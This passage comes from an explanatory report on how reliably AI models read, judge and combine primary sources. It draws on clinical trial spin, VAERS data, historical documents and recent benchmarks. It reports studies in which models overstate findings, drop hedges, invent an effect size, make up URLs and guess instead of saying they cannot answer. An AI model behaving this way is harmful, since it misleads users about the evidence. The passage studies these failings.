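These rates apply only to trials with a non-significant primary outcome, and the reports are now 20 years old. Later researchers found similar or higher rates in narrower fields. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found spin in the abstract's conclusion in 44 of 78 such acupuncture trials, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin somewhere in the abstract in 40 of 51 such dental trials.

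In the dentistry trials, the most common kind of spin in the results section was to compare each group with its own starting point instead of with the other group. Suppose a trial gives 50 patients a new painkiller and 50 a placebo. On a 100-point scale, pain falls by an average of 20 points with the drug and 17 with the placebo, and the standard deviation of these changes is 25 in both groups. Each average then has a standard error of $25/\sqrt{50} \approx 3.54$, and the difference between them has a standard error of 5:

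$$z_{\text{drug}} = \frac{20}{3.54} \approx 5.6 \qquad z_{\text{placebo}} = \frac{17}{3.54} \approx 4.8 \qquad z_{\text{difference}} = \frac{20 - 17}{5} = 0.6$$

A trial's authors can truthfully write that pain fell significantly in patients who took the drug, even if it also fell significantly in patients who took the placebo. The test of the drug is the difference between the two groups, which may be nowhere near significant. A model that quoted the authors' sentence and linked the report would be citing a primary source accurately, but its user would probably believe the trial had shown that the drug works.

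An expert knows to find the primary outcome and compare the groups on it, whatever the authors conclude. Careful systematic reviewers do this routinely, since they pool the trials' numbers and not their conclusions. But expertise protects readers less when they read only the abstract. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which 300 clinicians who had written up, run or reviewed trials each read an abstract with or without spin. Those who read one with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial.

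Reading the full report helps, but half of the reports in Boutron's sample also had spin in the main text's conclusions. A trial registry can help more if the researchers entered their primary outcome before the trial began, because a reader can then check whether the published report emphasises something else. Even so, the acupuncture study found spin in 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance.

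### Vaccine reports without a comparison group

The US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems that people had after a vaccination. Each report is original evidence that somebody reported a problem, but it does not establish that the vaccine caused it. The reports can therefore mislead readers into treating the number of reported deaths as the number of deaths that vaccines caused.

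VAERS (2025) encourages doctors to report a problem even if they aren't sure the vaccine caused it, so the database contains coincidences as well as real side effects. The Association of Health Care Journalists notes that it even includes car accidents. An older information page on VAERS warns that the reports are unverified, that many events go unreported, and that the database has no comparison rates for unvaccinated people.

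A simple formula shows why these gaps matter. Let $D$ be the number of people vaccinated, $b$ the chance that a person would have had the problem anyway, $e$ the extra chance due to the vaccine, and $r$ the share of cases that somebody reports. The expected number of reports is

$$N = r \times D \times (b + e)$$

Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine, and people of their age have two heart attacks per thousand each year. About 384 of the 10 million would then have a heart attack in the week after vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless. If VAERS has 96 reports of such heart attacks, doctors may have reported a quarter of the 384 coincidental ones, with the vaccine causing none. Or they may have reported a tenth of 960 heart attacks, 576 of which the vaccine caused. Even a careful reader couldn't tell from the reports which had happened, because they would be the same in both cases.

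A program that counts every report in the public VAERS files as a separate patient will count some people more than once. Until May 2025, the files held only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. According to the official guide to VAERS, they now also include later reports on the same patient.

Here the expert mostly contributes other data. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* explains that officials use VAERS reports to spot unusual patterns, which they can investigate with other systems such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network that draws on health records. A model can properly cite VAERS to show that people reported heart attacks after a vaccine, but it needs a study with a comparison group to say whether the vaccine caused them.

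### Pardon letters and their genre

In sixteenth-century France, people who had killed someone could ask the king for a letter of remission. In the London Review of Books, Colin Jones explains that such a letter spared them the uncertainties of royal justice and the revenge of the victim's family and friends. Each letter includes an account of the crime. Natalie Zemon Davis studied several hundred of them for her book *Fiction in the Archives* (1987).

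The king was likely to pardon killings done in sudden anger or self-defence. Someone who had planned a murder therefore had good reason to describe it as a quarrel that got out of hand, or not to apply at all. A reader who took the letters as a record of how people came to kill would conclude that most killers acted in sudden anger or self-defence. So Davis reads the stories alongside the law of homicide and the period's ideas about "hot anger", according to The Book Catapult's description of her book.

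By "fiction," Davis meant the craft of turning events into a story, and she didn't dismiss the letters as lies. History Today's *Make Believe* stresses that people seeking a pardon could still be telling the truth as they saw it. The letters are excellent evidence of which stories people thought would win a pardon, but much weaker evidence of how the victims died.

Comparing the petitioners' letters with one another wouldn't reveal the problem, because people who all faced the same law and wanted the same thing could tell similar stories without copying each other. A historian who knows the genre expects the agreement and gives it little weight. Modern documents with a standard purpose, such as insurance claims and grant applications, call for similar caution.

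### Real documents, false history

The American historian Deborah Lipstadt wrote in *Denying the Holocaust* that David Irving, a British author of books on Nazi Germany, distorted evidence to exonerate Hitler. Irving sued her and her publisher, Penguin Books, for libel. The defence asked Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, to examine Irving's work. The judge found against Irving in April 2000, ruling that he had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence", according to the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*.

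Many of the documents Irving cited were real. On 30 November 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, telephoned his subordinate Reinhard Heydrich from Hitler's headquarters and wrote in his log, "Jew-transport from Berlin. No liquidation." In *Hitler's War* (1977), Irving called this "incontrovertible evidence" that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews. Evans points out in *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial* that the German word for "transport" is singular and refers to one trainload. Himmler's appointments show that he met Hitler at 2.30 p.m., an hour after the call, and there is no evidence that Hitler ordered the call. The SS had already shot the people from the train in Riga that morning. The German historians Martin Broszat and Eberhard Jäckel had also noted that an intervention by Hitler to save one trainload would suggest an exception to a general policy of killing.

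Irving also claimed that Himmler had ordered the next day that Jews were to stay where they were. Himmler had actually written that administrative leaders of the SS "haben zu bleiben" ("have to stay"), and Irving had read "haben" as "Juden" ("Jews"). The judgment, published by the Network of Concerned Historians, records his explanation that he had innocently misread difficult handwriting. Evans thought the misreading was deliberate. Either way, a reader who didn't know German or had no practice with the old script could have looked at the page and missed the error.

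In another case, Irving relied on half of a statement by Walter Bruns, a German officer in Allied captivity. Bruns said a younger officer had shown him an order after the shootings in Riga. Mass shootings of this kind were to stop, and in future the killing was "to be done more cautiously". Irving presented the first part as evidence that Hitler had ended the shootings, and told the court that the second was only a sneering aside.

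A fourth document shows how much the meaning of a paper can depend on the file it came from. A typed note from the Reich Ministry of Justice records a senior official, Hans Lammers, as saying that Hitler had repeatedly wanted the "solution of the Jewish Question" put off until after the war. Irving argued that this was incompatible with an order for urgent extermination. The note has no date, signature or reference number, so Evans tried to work out its context from the surrounding papers. It is in a 204-page collection assembled after 1945, but it shares an older page numbering with four other documents, and an American list from 1946 groups the same five together. Three of the other four belong to discussions in spring 1942 about people of partly Jewish descent and Jews married to non-Jewish Germans. The remaining one, from November 1941, concerns Jews' rights in court.

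Evans concluded that the note's context can't be established beyond reasonable doubt. He thought it unlikely that the note was unrelated to the other four, or that it belonged with the one from 1941, which leaves the narrower discussions of spring 1942 as the most likely subject. A model that retrieved only a scan of the original note would have none of this information.

Knowledge of the archives didn't make Irving reliable. At the trial, JTA reported, Evans agreed that Irving had a very wide knowledge of the sources and had discovered many new documents, but objected to how he used them. Relying on secondary sources was no safer in this case, because Irving's books were among them. Evans writes that before his investigation, historians widely assumed Irving's scholarship was acceptable.

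### When is a fish a "tangible object"?

The original is most clearly the best source when the claim is about a statute's wording, but the wording doesn't always tell readers what the law is. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress made it a crime to destroy "any record, document, or tangible object" in order to obstruct a federal investigation. John Yates, a commercial fisherman in Florida, was accused of having his crew throw undersized red grouper overboard after an officer told him to keep the fish as evidence. A jury convicted him under this law.

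In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out that conviction by five votes to four. The leading opinion held that "tangible object" in this statute covers only objects used to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive. The four dissenting justices replied that a fish is obviously a tangible object. The decision did not change the statute's wording, so a model that read only the statute could quote it perfectly and still wrongly tell a fisherman that he had committed this particular crime.

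The missing information is in another primary source, the court's decision. A lawyer knows to look for that decision and can interpret it. Only four justices signed the leading opinion, and a fifth agreed with the result on narrower grounds, so a lawyer has to work out how far the ruling extends to objects other than fish. The statute alone would also be a poor guide to Yates's legal position, because other laws forbid destroying evidence and his conviction under one of them still stood.

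### How historians and students read the same texts

In *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), the psychologist Samuel Wineburg compared how eight historians and eight high-school students read eight texts about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began in 1775. The texts included eyewitness accounts, newspaper articles, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a novel. The participants thought aloud as they read, and ranked the texts by how much they trusted them.

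Wineburg identified three habits in the historians' reading. Sourcing means checking who wrote a document, and in what circumstances, before reading it. Corroboration means comparing documents with one another, and contextualization means placing a document in the time and place it came from. The historians looked at the source first 98 percent of the time, while the students did so 31 percent of the time.

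The students were good readers in the ordinary sense. They averaged 1227 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and could summarise the texts and answer questions about them. Knowing more facts about the Revolution doesn't explain the historians' advantage either. Four of the eight historians didn't specialise in American history, and two students outscored one of the historians on a short quiz about the period. A medievalist who answered only a third of the questions still recognised that a colonial leader's letter was written to win over opinion in England.

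One historian came across a claim that the colonists had been drawn up in "regular order". He remembered a description of their formation, looked back and found that it came from the novel, so he disregarded it. One student distrusted the novel at first but had absorbed details from it by the time he reached the last document.

The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel. In the textbook, the colonists "stood their ground", which contradicts the original British and American accounts. Some students trusted the textbook most, and one described it as "just reporting the facts". Simple advice to non-experts is therefore hard to give, since the students missed much of what the historians saw in the original documents, but some also trusted a poor secondary source over the originals because it sounded neutral.

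The study was small, and Wineburg measured how people read, not how many of their conclusions were true. The historians could also be wrong. Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, called the colonists "peasants" in his diary, and two historians, one of whom took part only in the pilot study, read this as upper-class contempt. Wineburg checked a historical dictionary and found that in 1775 the word could be an insult or just mean people who worked the land, so he left the question open. In a later paper, he notes that the historians often doubted their own interpretations, while the students settled on one quickly and rarely reconsidered it.

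In *Historical Thinking*, Waring and Cowgill partly repeated the exercise with teachers and students and found that they too lacked skills the historians had shown, so teaching the subject evidently doesn't guarantee those skills.

### Experts also go back to the originals

A defender of primary sources can reply that experts exposed most of these errors by returning to the originals. Boutron's readers worked through the trial reports, and Evans followed Irving's footnotes to the documents, as the website Holocaust Denial on Trial describes. Nobody could have discovered from a summary of Himmler's log that the disputed word was "haben", so the mistake would have survived if everyone had relied on Irving's account.

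This is a good argument for keeping originals available and having experts read them. It applies less well to VAERS, where the answer comes from data that the reports don't contain. It also doesn't settle what a non-expert should do, because the experts succeeded by using knowledge and habits that a non-expert may lack.

It is safer for a non-expert to read a document alongside what specialists have written about it than to rely on the document alone or defer to the nearest secondary source, as the textbook and Irving's books show. Broszat identified the single trainload in 1977, the year *Hitler's War* came out, so a reader who looked for other historians' views of the phone log could have found the objection more than 20 years before the trial.

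A non-expert can also learn some of the experts' checks. Finding a trial's primary outcome or looking for later rulings on a statute takes a few minutes, but deciphering Himmler's handwriting or dating an unsigned note from the papers around it takes much more training. A model's reliability with originals therefore depends partly on which of these tasks the question requires, and on whether the model reads more like Wineburg's historians or his students.

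## How well models read and combine original evidence

To use original documents as a specialist does, a model has to extract the findings from each one, judge how far to trust them, and combine them with others that disagree. Current models extract findings well, but they often state them more strongly than the source does. They judge sources less reliably, particularly when nobody tells them what to check. They are weakest at combining findings. In a September 2026 test, even the best model fell far short of published systematic reviews.

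### Extracting what one document says

The newest evidence comes from *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), released in late November. It tested four agents on 65 questions about treatments, taken from Cochrane reviews published since July. The agents ran on open-weight models small enough for a laptop. They could search two medical indexes and read abstracts, and another model graded their answers against the reviews' conclusions.

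The agents had read the review's abstract before writing 639 of their answers. Almost all of these had the right direction of effect and the right estimate. Only 15, or 2.3 percent, failed, all because of citation penalties. Agents that never found the review failed on 29.8 percent of their answers. These results show that even small models can relay an expert synthesis once they have it open. But the gap is partly due to the review also being the answer key, so it isn't evidence that reviews are more accurate than trials.

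Models can also copy figures out of trial reports. Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested otto-SR, a system that automates much of a systematic review. It extracted 93.1 percent of the data correctly, against 79.7 percent for human researchers. According to the paper's revised version, the humans were at graduate level and the test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies. At otto-SR's error rate, a table with two figures from each of 40 trials would still contain five or six mistakes.

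Outright contradiction seems rare in short summaries. *SciZoom* (2026) tested models on summarizing machine-learning papers, and fewer than 0.4 percent of their one-line summaries contradicted the full abstract.

### Findings stated too strongly

A summary can overstate its source without contradicting it. Cochrane's reviewers match their wording to the GRADE rating, so they write that a treatment "may" reduce deaths if the evidence is of low certainty and "probably" reduces them if it is of moderate certainty. Gumus found wording stronger than the rating allowed in 114 of the 639 answers by agents that had read the review. Agents failed to use the right wording in 48 percent of answers on low-certainty evidence, compared with 10 percent on high-certainty evidence. Usually the agent named roughly the right level of certainty but then described the effect as if it were settled.

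Many of these answers stated plainly that a treatment makes "little or no difference". Physicians are still reviewing whether to count that as overstatement, so the true rate may be lower.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten older models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and several versions of Claude, and found a similar tendency to broaden conclusions in six of them. The study compared 4,900 summaries with the original abstracts or articles and looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on who was studied, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

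The conclusion of one trial was that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B model described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the comparison and the time limit, and added a claim about safety.

Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee told some models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. The table gives the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which had one.

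| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Across all tests on abstracts, summaries by the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the originals. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is part of the cause, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident ones.

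The study also compared the models' summaries of 100 full-length medical articles with summaries by the experts who write NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of a broad conclusion. In the paper's abstract, this becomes "nearly five times more likely", which is too strong. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, their odds would be 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, or 68 percent of the models' summaries, which is a little over twice as many. The experts were a demanding comparison, since they write for other doctors. University press offices, which exaggerated a third or more of the findings in Sumner's study, might have done no better than the models.

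Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are harmless. If researchers wrote that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats and a model writes that it "does not", the model has broadened the claim, but few readers would be misled. Their rates therefore measure a tendency to broaden claims more than the number of serious errors. The tendency evidently persists in newer models, since the agents in *EvidenceAgentBench* also drop hedges.

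Primary sources may also contain less hedging than they used to. *SciZoom* reports that cautious language in the abstracts of machine-learning papers fell by 22.8 percent after researchers began writing with language models. A model that reproduces such an abstract faithfully may still convey more confidence than the researchers had.

### Judging how good a study is

Models rate a trial's risk of bias well when the criteria are explicit. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites a 2024 study in which models were over 85 percent accurate with a checklist that relies mainly on finding statements in the text. A 2025 study found accuracy as low as 57 percent with RoB 2, Cochrane's newer tool, which requires more judgement.

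Otto-SR did much better. Its RoB 2 ratings had an agreement score of 0.98 with the reference ratings, where 1 is complete agreement. On a tool for studies of diagnostic tests, the score was 0.74. The difference from the earlier results may come from the system's design, since some of the earlier researchers gave a model only the tool's questions, without examples. It may also come from the measure, which can produce higher scores than accuracy if it counts near misses as partly correct.

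There is no perfect standard to compare the models with. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* that even experts assess risk of bias inconsistently, as Hartling's five reviewers did with Cochrane's earlier tool.

### Retracted papers

Whether a journal has retracted a paper is a much simpler question, but models often get it wrong. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles in the summer of 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, then asked whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 articles.

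Three tools sold for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not manage this for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on databases that are updated too rarely. The scoring was strict, because one wrong answer in five counted as failure and "heavily criticized" did not count as "retracted". But some tools also made the more dangerous mistake of presenting retracted work without a warning, which ChatGPT 5 did in its overviews for three of the 15 articles and SciSpace did for eight.

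Models that can't search do even worse. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models incorrectly classified the articles as not retracted in 82 to 88 percent of cases. They produced only 28 false claims of retraction for 34,070 valid articles.

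A denial from such a model is therefore almost worthless. Even the best of the three denied 82 percent of real retractions and nearly all false ones, so a denial multiplies the odds that a paper has been retracted by about 0.82. If one paper in ten on a reading list had been retracted, a denial would lower a paper's chance of being retracted from 10 percent to about 8. A claim that a paper *has* been retracted deserves attention, though the reasons the models gave were often wrong.

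The risk also depends on which papers a model uses. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes 93 questions, each based on a retracted paper about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 of its answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at finding the specific paper behind a question, which made the problem worse.

Developers can fix much of this without a more capable model by having software check each paper against a retraction database. A model relying only on its training can't identify papers that were retracted afterward.

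### Historical documents

Tests in history come closer to measuring whether models read like Wineburg's historians, who checked who had written a document and placed it in its period before relying on it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers fit the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. No model was fully persuasive, though the researchers saw clear progress. Models were worse at writing an answer that suited the period than at choosing one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could usually recognize the weakness of their own answers, so a second pass to look for anachronisms might catch some of their mistakes.

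*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions from the history paper of the matura, Poland's school-leaving exam. The models scored near the maximum but did worse on Polish history than on world history. One of their two recurring errors was to reason from a source's content instead of analysing the source itself. A model making this error might take the steel output on a government poster as a fact about the economy, when the question is why the government printed the poster.

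Wineburg's students had the same weakness, though they also did well on ordinary reading tests. A near-perfect exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model reads like a historian.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, tested 18 models on the history of the Chinese imperial examinations and found that even the best struggled with complex research questions. Models have improved a great deal on factual knowledge, however. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, models of the GPT-4o generation scored between 33.6 and 46 percent on a test of historical knowledge where guessing would score 25 percent.

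### Combining studies that disagree

Researchers can test whether a model can combine studies itself only if they hide the review that has already combined them. Gumus repeated 40 of the questions, hiding every Cochrane review and anything dated after the reviewers' own search. The agents' average scores fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57.

Part of the fall came from agents running out of messages, which has little to do with weighing evidence. In 43 of 160 runs, the agent never answered because it kept searching instead of reading what it had found. When Gumus doubled the message limit, two of the three agents he retested improved considerably, but most of the gap remained. Some of it may be impossible to close because the agents saw only abstracts, which don't always contain enough information to rebuild a pooled estimate.

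Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, ran a similar test with stronger models and open web search. Their software splits each answer into single facts and compares them with the Cochrane review. If an answer has $n$ facts, of which the review supports $s$ and contradicts $c$, its precision is

$$P = \frac{s}{n}\left(1 - \frac{c}{n}\right)$$

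Recall, $R$, is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the answer covers. The overall score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the review supports ten of an answer's 20 facts and contradicts two, the answer's precision is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If the answer also covers half of the reviewers' facts, its score is 0.47.

With the reviews hidden, OpenAI's o3-deep-research was the best system in the first round of tests, scoring 0.337. In September, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models on 185 recent reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The reviewers' own conclusions, put through the same process, scored 0.95.

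These scores make the models look worse than they are. In the example above, the review neither supports nor contradicts eight of the 20 facts. Some of the eight may be true, but deleting them all would raise the score to 0.58. The 0.95 comes from grading the reviewers against themselves, and no one knows what a second team of experts would score if they answered the same questions without seeing the review.

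The contradictions are harder to excuse because some concerned the main point, such as whether a treatment helped. With the reviews hidden, 73 percent of o3-deep-research's answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, though only 6.3 percent of its facts did. Long answers are likely to contain at least one contradiction even when the error rate is low. Jung and colleagues examined 20 logs and found that the agent made errors in combining the evidence in 18 of them, for example by inventing an effect size that none of its sources contained. They found errors in searching for or choosing sources in only six.

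In the same study, searching the original literature gave six models almost no advantage over answering from memory. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory and 0.300 when it could search for studies but not see the review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 and 0.297, and the scores of four open-weight models also changed very little. One reason may be that a smaller model summarized each web page before the agent saw it, so the agents were often reading summaries of the originals. Jung and colleagues don't report scores from memory for the September models, which may make better use of what they find.

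Access to the review helped most systems but didn't make them reliable. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, scored 0.384 with the reviews available online. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, scored 0.522, and about half of its answers contradicted the review on at least one point. Jung and colleagues blame poor synthesis, but *EvidenceAgentBench* suggests that the tools may not always have found and opened the review.

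### When the model is given the right studies

An agent that searches can miss studies, so the fairest test of how well a model combines evidence is to give it the studies the systematic reviewers used. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The model reads the abstracts, or the full reports where these are free to reuse, and decides whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there was too little data.

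The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4 percent. DeepSeek V3 therefore disagreed with the reviewers on about 38 percent, close to the 35 percent assumed for misreading a drug's trials in the earlier invented example. Both models are now old, and September's results suggest that newer ones would do better. A mismatch also isn't always the model's mistake, since competent review teams sometimes disagree.

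Accuracy rose substantially as models grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but very little beyond that. Accuracy fell with longer material. These reviews had at most 12 references each, so that drop is a problem for a model that has to read 40 full reports. Extra training on medical texts did not help, and models that reason before answering were not consistently better.

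Models did worst when the correct answer was that the effect is uncertain. Suppose four small, unblinded trials all favour a drug. A reviewer may conclude that the effect is uncertain because the same flaw could explain all four results, while a model that adds up the findings will report a benefit. Polzak and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence first, but the problem remained. So a model may be able to grade studies when asked but still not give weak ones less weight.

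Polzak and colleagues also infer a lack of scepticism towards weak studies from another result, but this evidence is less convincing. DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when every study agreed with the reviewers, but only 41 percent when none did. They measured agreement by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from each study alone. If it misread a study, the study would appear to disagree with the reviewers, and the same misreading could then make its final answer wrong. Some of the gap may therefore reflect poor reading.

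*Generics in science communication* (2026) points out that experts learn to correct for unpublished negative results, while models may not notice that these results are missing.

### Automating the whole review

Otto-SR's results seem to conflict with this. The system repeated and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that Cao estimates would take people about 12 years. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the extra ones may be newer than the reviews. With the added studies, two results became statistically significant and one stopped being significant.

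The otto-SR system was also better than people at screening, the step in which reviewers decide which of thousands of search results belong in the review. For every 100 eligible studies, it would miss about three and the human researchers about 18. It was nearly as good as they were at rejecting irrelevant studies.

The tasks differ, however. Otto-SR worked on questions that the original reviewers had already framed. It made many narrow decisions, such as whether a study met the criteria or how many patients had died, and two people checked the results before a formula combined the numbers in meta-analyses. In MedEvidence and in Jung's tests, the model had to weigh all the evidence and write the conclusion in a single step.

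The choice of model doesn't explain the difference between the Otto-SR and MedEvidence results. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system uses models such as GPT-4.1, which matched the reviewers on only 60 percent of the MedEvidence questions. So the same model can perform well or poorly, depending on how a system's developers divide up the work and who checks it.

Otto-SR had not been released to the public as of 2026, so outsiders can't readily test it on other topics. But an ordinary agent could copy part of its method when no recent review exists. It could write down its criteria, put each trial's figures and flaws in a table, calculate the pooled estimate with code and show the user the table. The user could then correct a wrong figure or object to a trial's exclusion, which they can't do when the agent gives only a paragraph.

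## Which sources models prefer and cite

A model's answer depends on which sources it finds and which it relies on when they disagree. In controlled tests, models favor information from government agencies and newspapers over information from individuals, though repeating a claim can reverse that preference. In everyday use, chatbots often cite the websites of well-known institutions, and ChatGPT seems to have started citing government sites more often in August 2026. These findings don't show that models favor primary sources, because an institution's website may contain the original evidence or only a summary of it.

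### Conflicting claims from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't settle the conflict using facts learned in training.

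The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source, which could be a government agency, a newspaper, a social media user or a named private person. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, since models tend to favor an option for its position. They measured how far the sources changed a model's answer:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

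Suppose a model assigns a 55 percent probability to a birth year of 1962 when neither table has a source. If that probability rises to 70 percent when the researchers attribute 1962 to a civil registry and 1958 to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

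This source hierarchy may not be based on closeness to the evidence. The researchers matched the agencies to the subject, so a claim about a person might come from a civil registry. A registry entry is arguably the original record of a birth, while a newspaper report is secondary. A model that preferred primary sources and a model that trusted officials would both choose the registry. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to make them choose between an official summary and a private person's original document.

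A model's statements about which sources it trusts do not reliably predict which ones it will choose. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two sources was more credible, the answers usually matched the models' behavior in the tests and were more emphatic. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named the kind of source it had significantly disfavored in the tests.

The models also tended not to leave conflicts unresolved. The researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, which was the sensible choice when two equally plausible tables had no sources. Only two models ever gave it more than half of the probability on average.

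### Repetition can outweigh the source

In another set of tests, a government agency supported one version of a fact and social media users supported the other. The researchers presented the social media version in three ways and measured how much each swayed the models, compared with a single table from one user.

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
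| One table, naming both users | 6.2 points |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

These models sided with social media whenever the table appeared twice, even if the same user was behind both copies, and kept to the government's version when one table named two users. A model that counted witnesses would instead have treated the first two cases alike and ignored the repetition in the third. The models showed no sign of following the historians' rule that copies count as one witness.

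Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and trained a copy of it to answer as though nothing had appeared twice. Let $U$ be a prompt that contains each table once and $R$ the same prompt with one table repeated. The training minimized

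$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U) \parallel f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(U) \parallel f_s(R)\big)$$

Here $f_t$ stands for the original model's probabilities, $f_s$ for the copy's, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart they are. The first term keeps the copy close to the original when nothing is repeated. The second term, which has four times the weight, penalizes the copy for changing its answer when something is repeated.

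The researchers trained the copy on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also added an instruction to consider credibility, so the results below reflect both the training and the instruction.

| Government agency against | Preference for the agency, before and after | Shift from repeating the other version, before and after |
|---|---|---|
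| A table with no source | 29.6 and 21.5 points | 45.9 and 9.6 points |
| A social media user | 3.4 and 9.1 points | 33.2 and 7.2 points |

Before training, the shift was larger than the preference in both rows, so repetition reversed the model's choice. Afterwards it was smaller.

A model should still give weight to independent observers, but the training examples contained only repetition, so the model could not learn the difference. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicate tables would have worked as well in their tests, but that duplicates are harder to identify on the web. A rewritten press release, for example, has different wording on every site.

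The models also had to choose between neat tables, without step-by-step reasoning. The tested models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may handle repetition better.

### Human and AI authorship

A label can also affect which documents a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) told three models whether a human or an AI had written each source document and asked them to attribute their answers. This information changed the quality of the models' attributions by 3 to 18 percent, and the models could be biased towards documents labeled as human work.

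Earlier researchers found that models may prefer text written by AI, and Abolghasemi and colleagues offer their result as a competing hypothesis. The worry for a model choosing between sources is that anyone can put a human name on a page, even falsely. The name also doesn't show whether the document is the original evidence.

### Links to copies of news stories

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot, could identify an original article from an excerpt. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, they took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers. They asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each article, making 1,600 queries in total.

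The researchers chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results. Even so, the tools sometimes linked to syndicated or copied versions or made up a URL. They also tended to guess when they couldn't identify the article. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citations.

A link to a faithful copy may support the sentence it follows, but the copy may lack later corrections. The researchers had explicitly asked for the original publisher, so the test also shows that a model can fail to cite an original for reasons unrelated to its preferences. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the failures may be less common now.

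### Health answers cite institutions, not studies

*Authority Signals in Claude AI Health Citations* (Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues, 2026) sorts 10,038 citations by the kind of organization behind each page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave these citations in February 2026 when answering 3,172 health questions based on common web searches.

| Organization | Share of citations |
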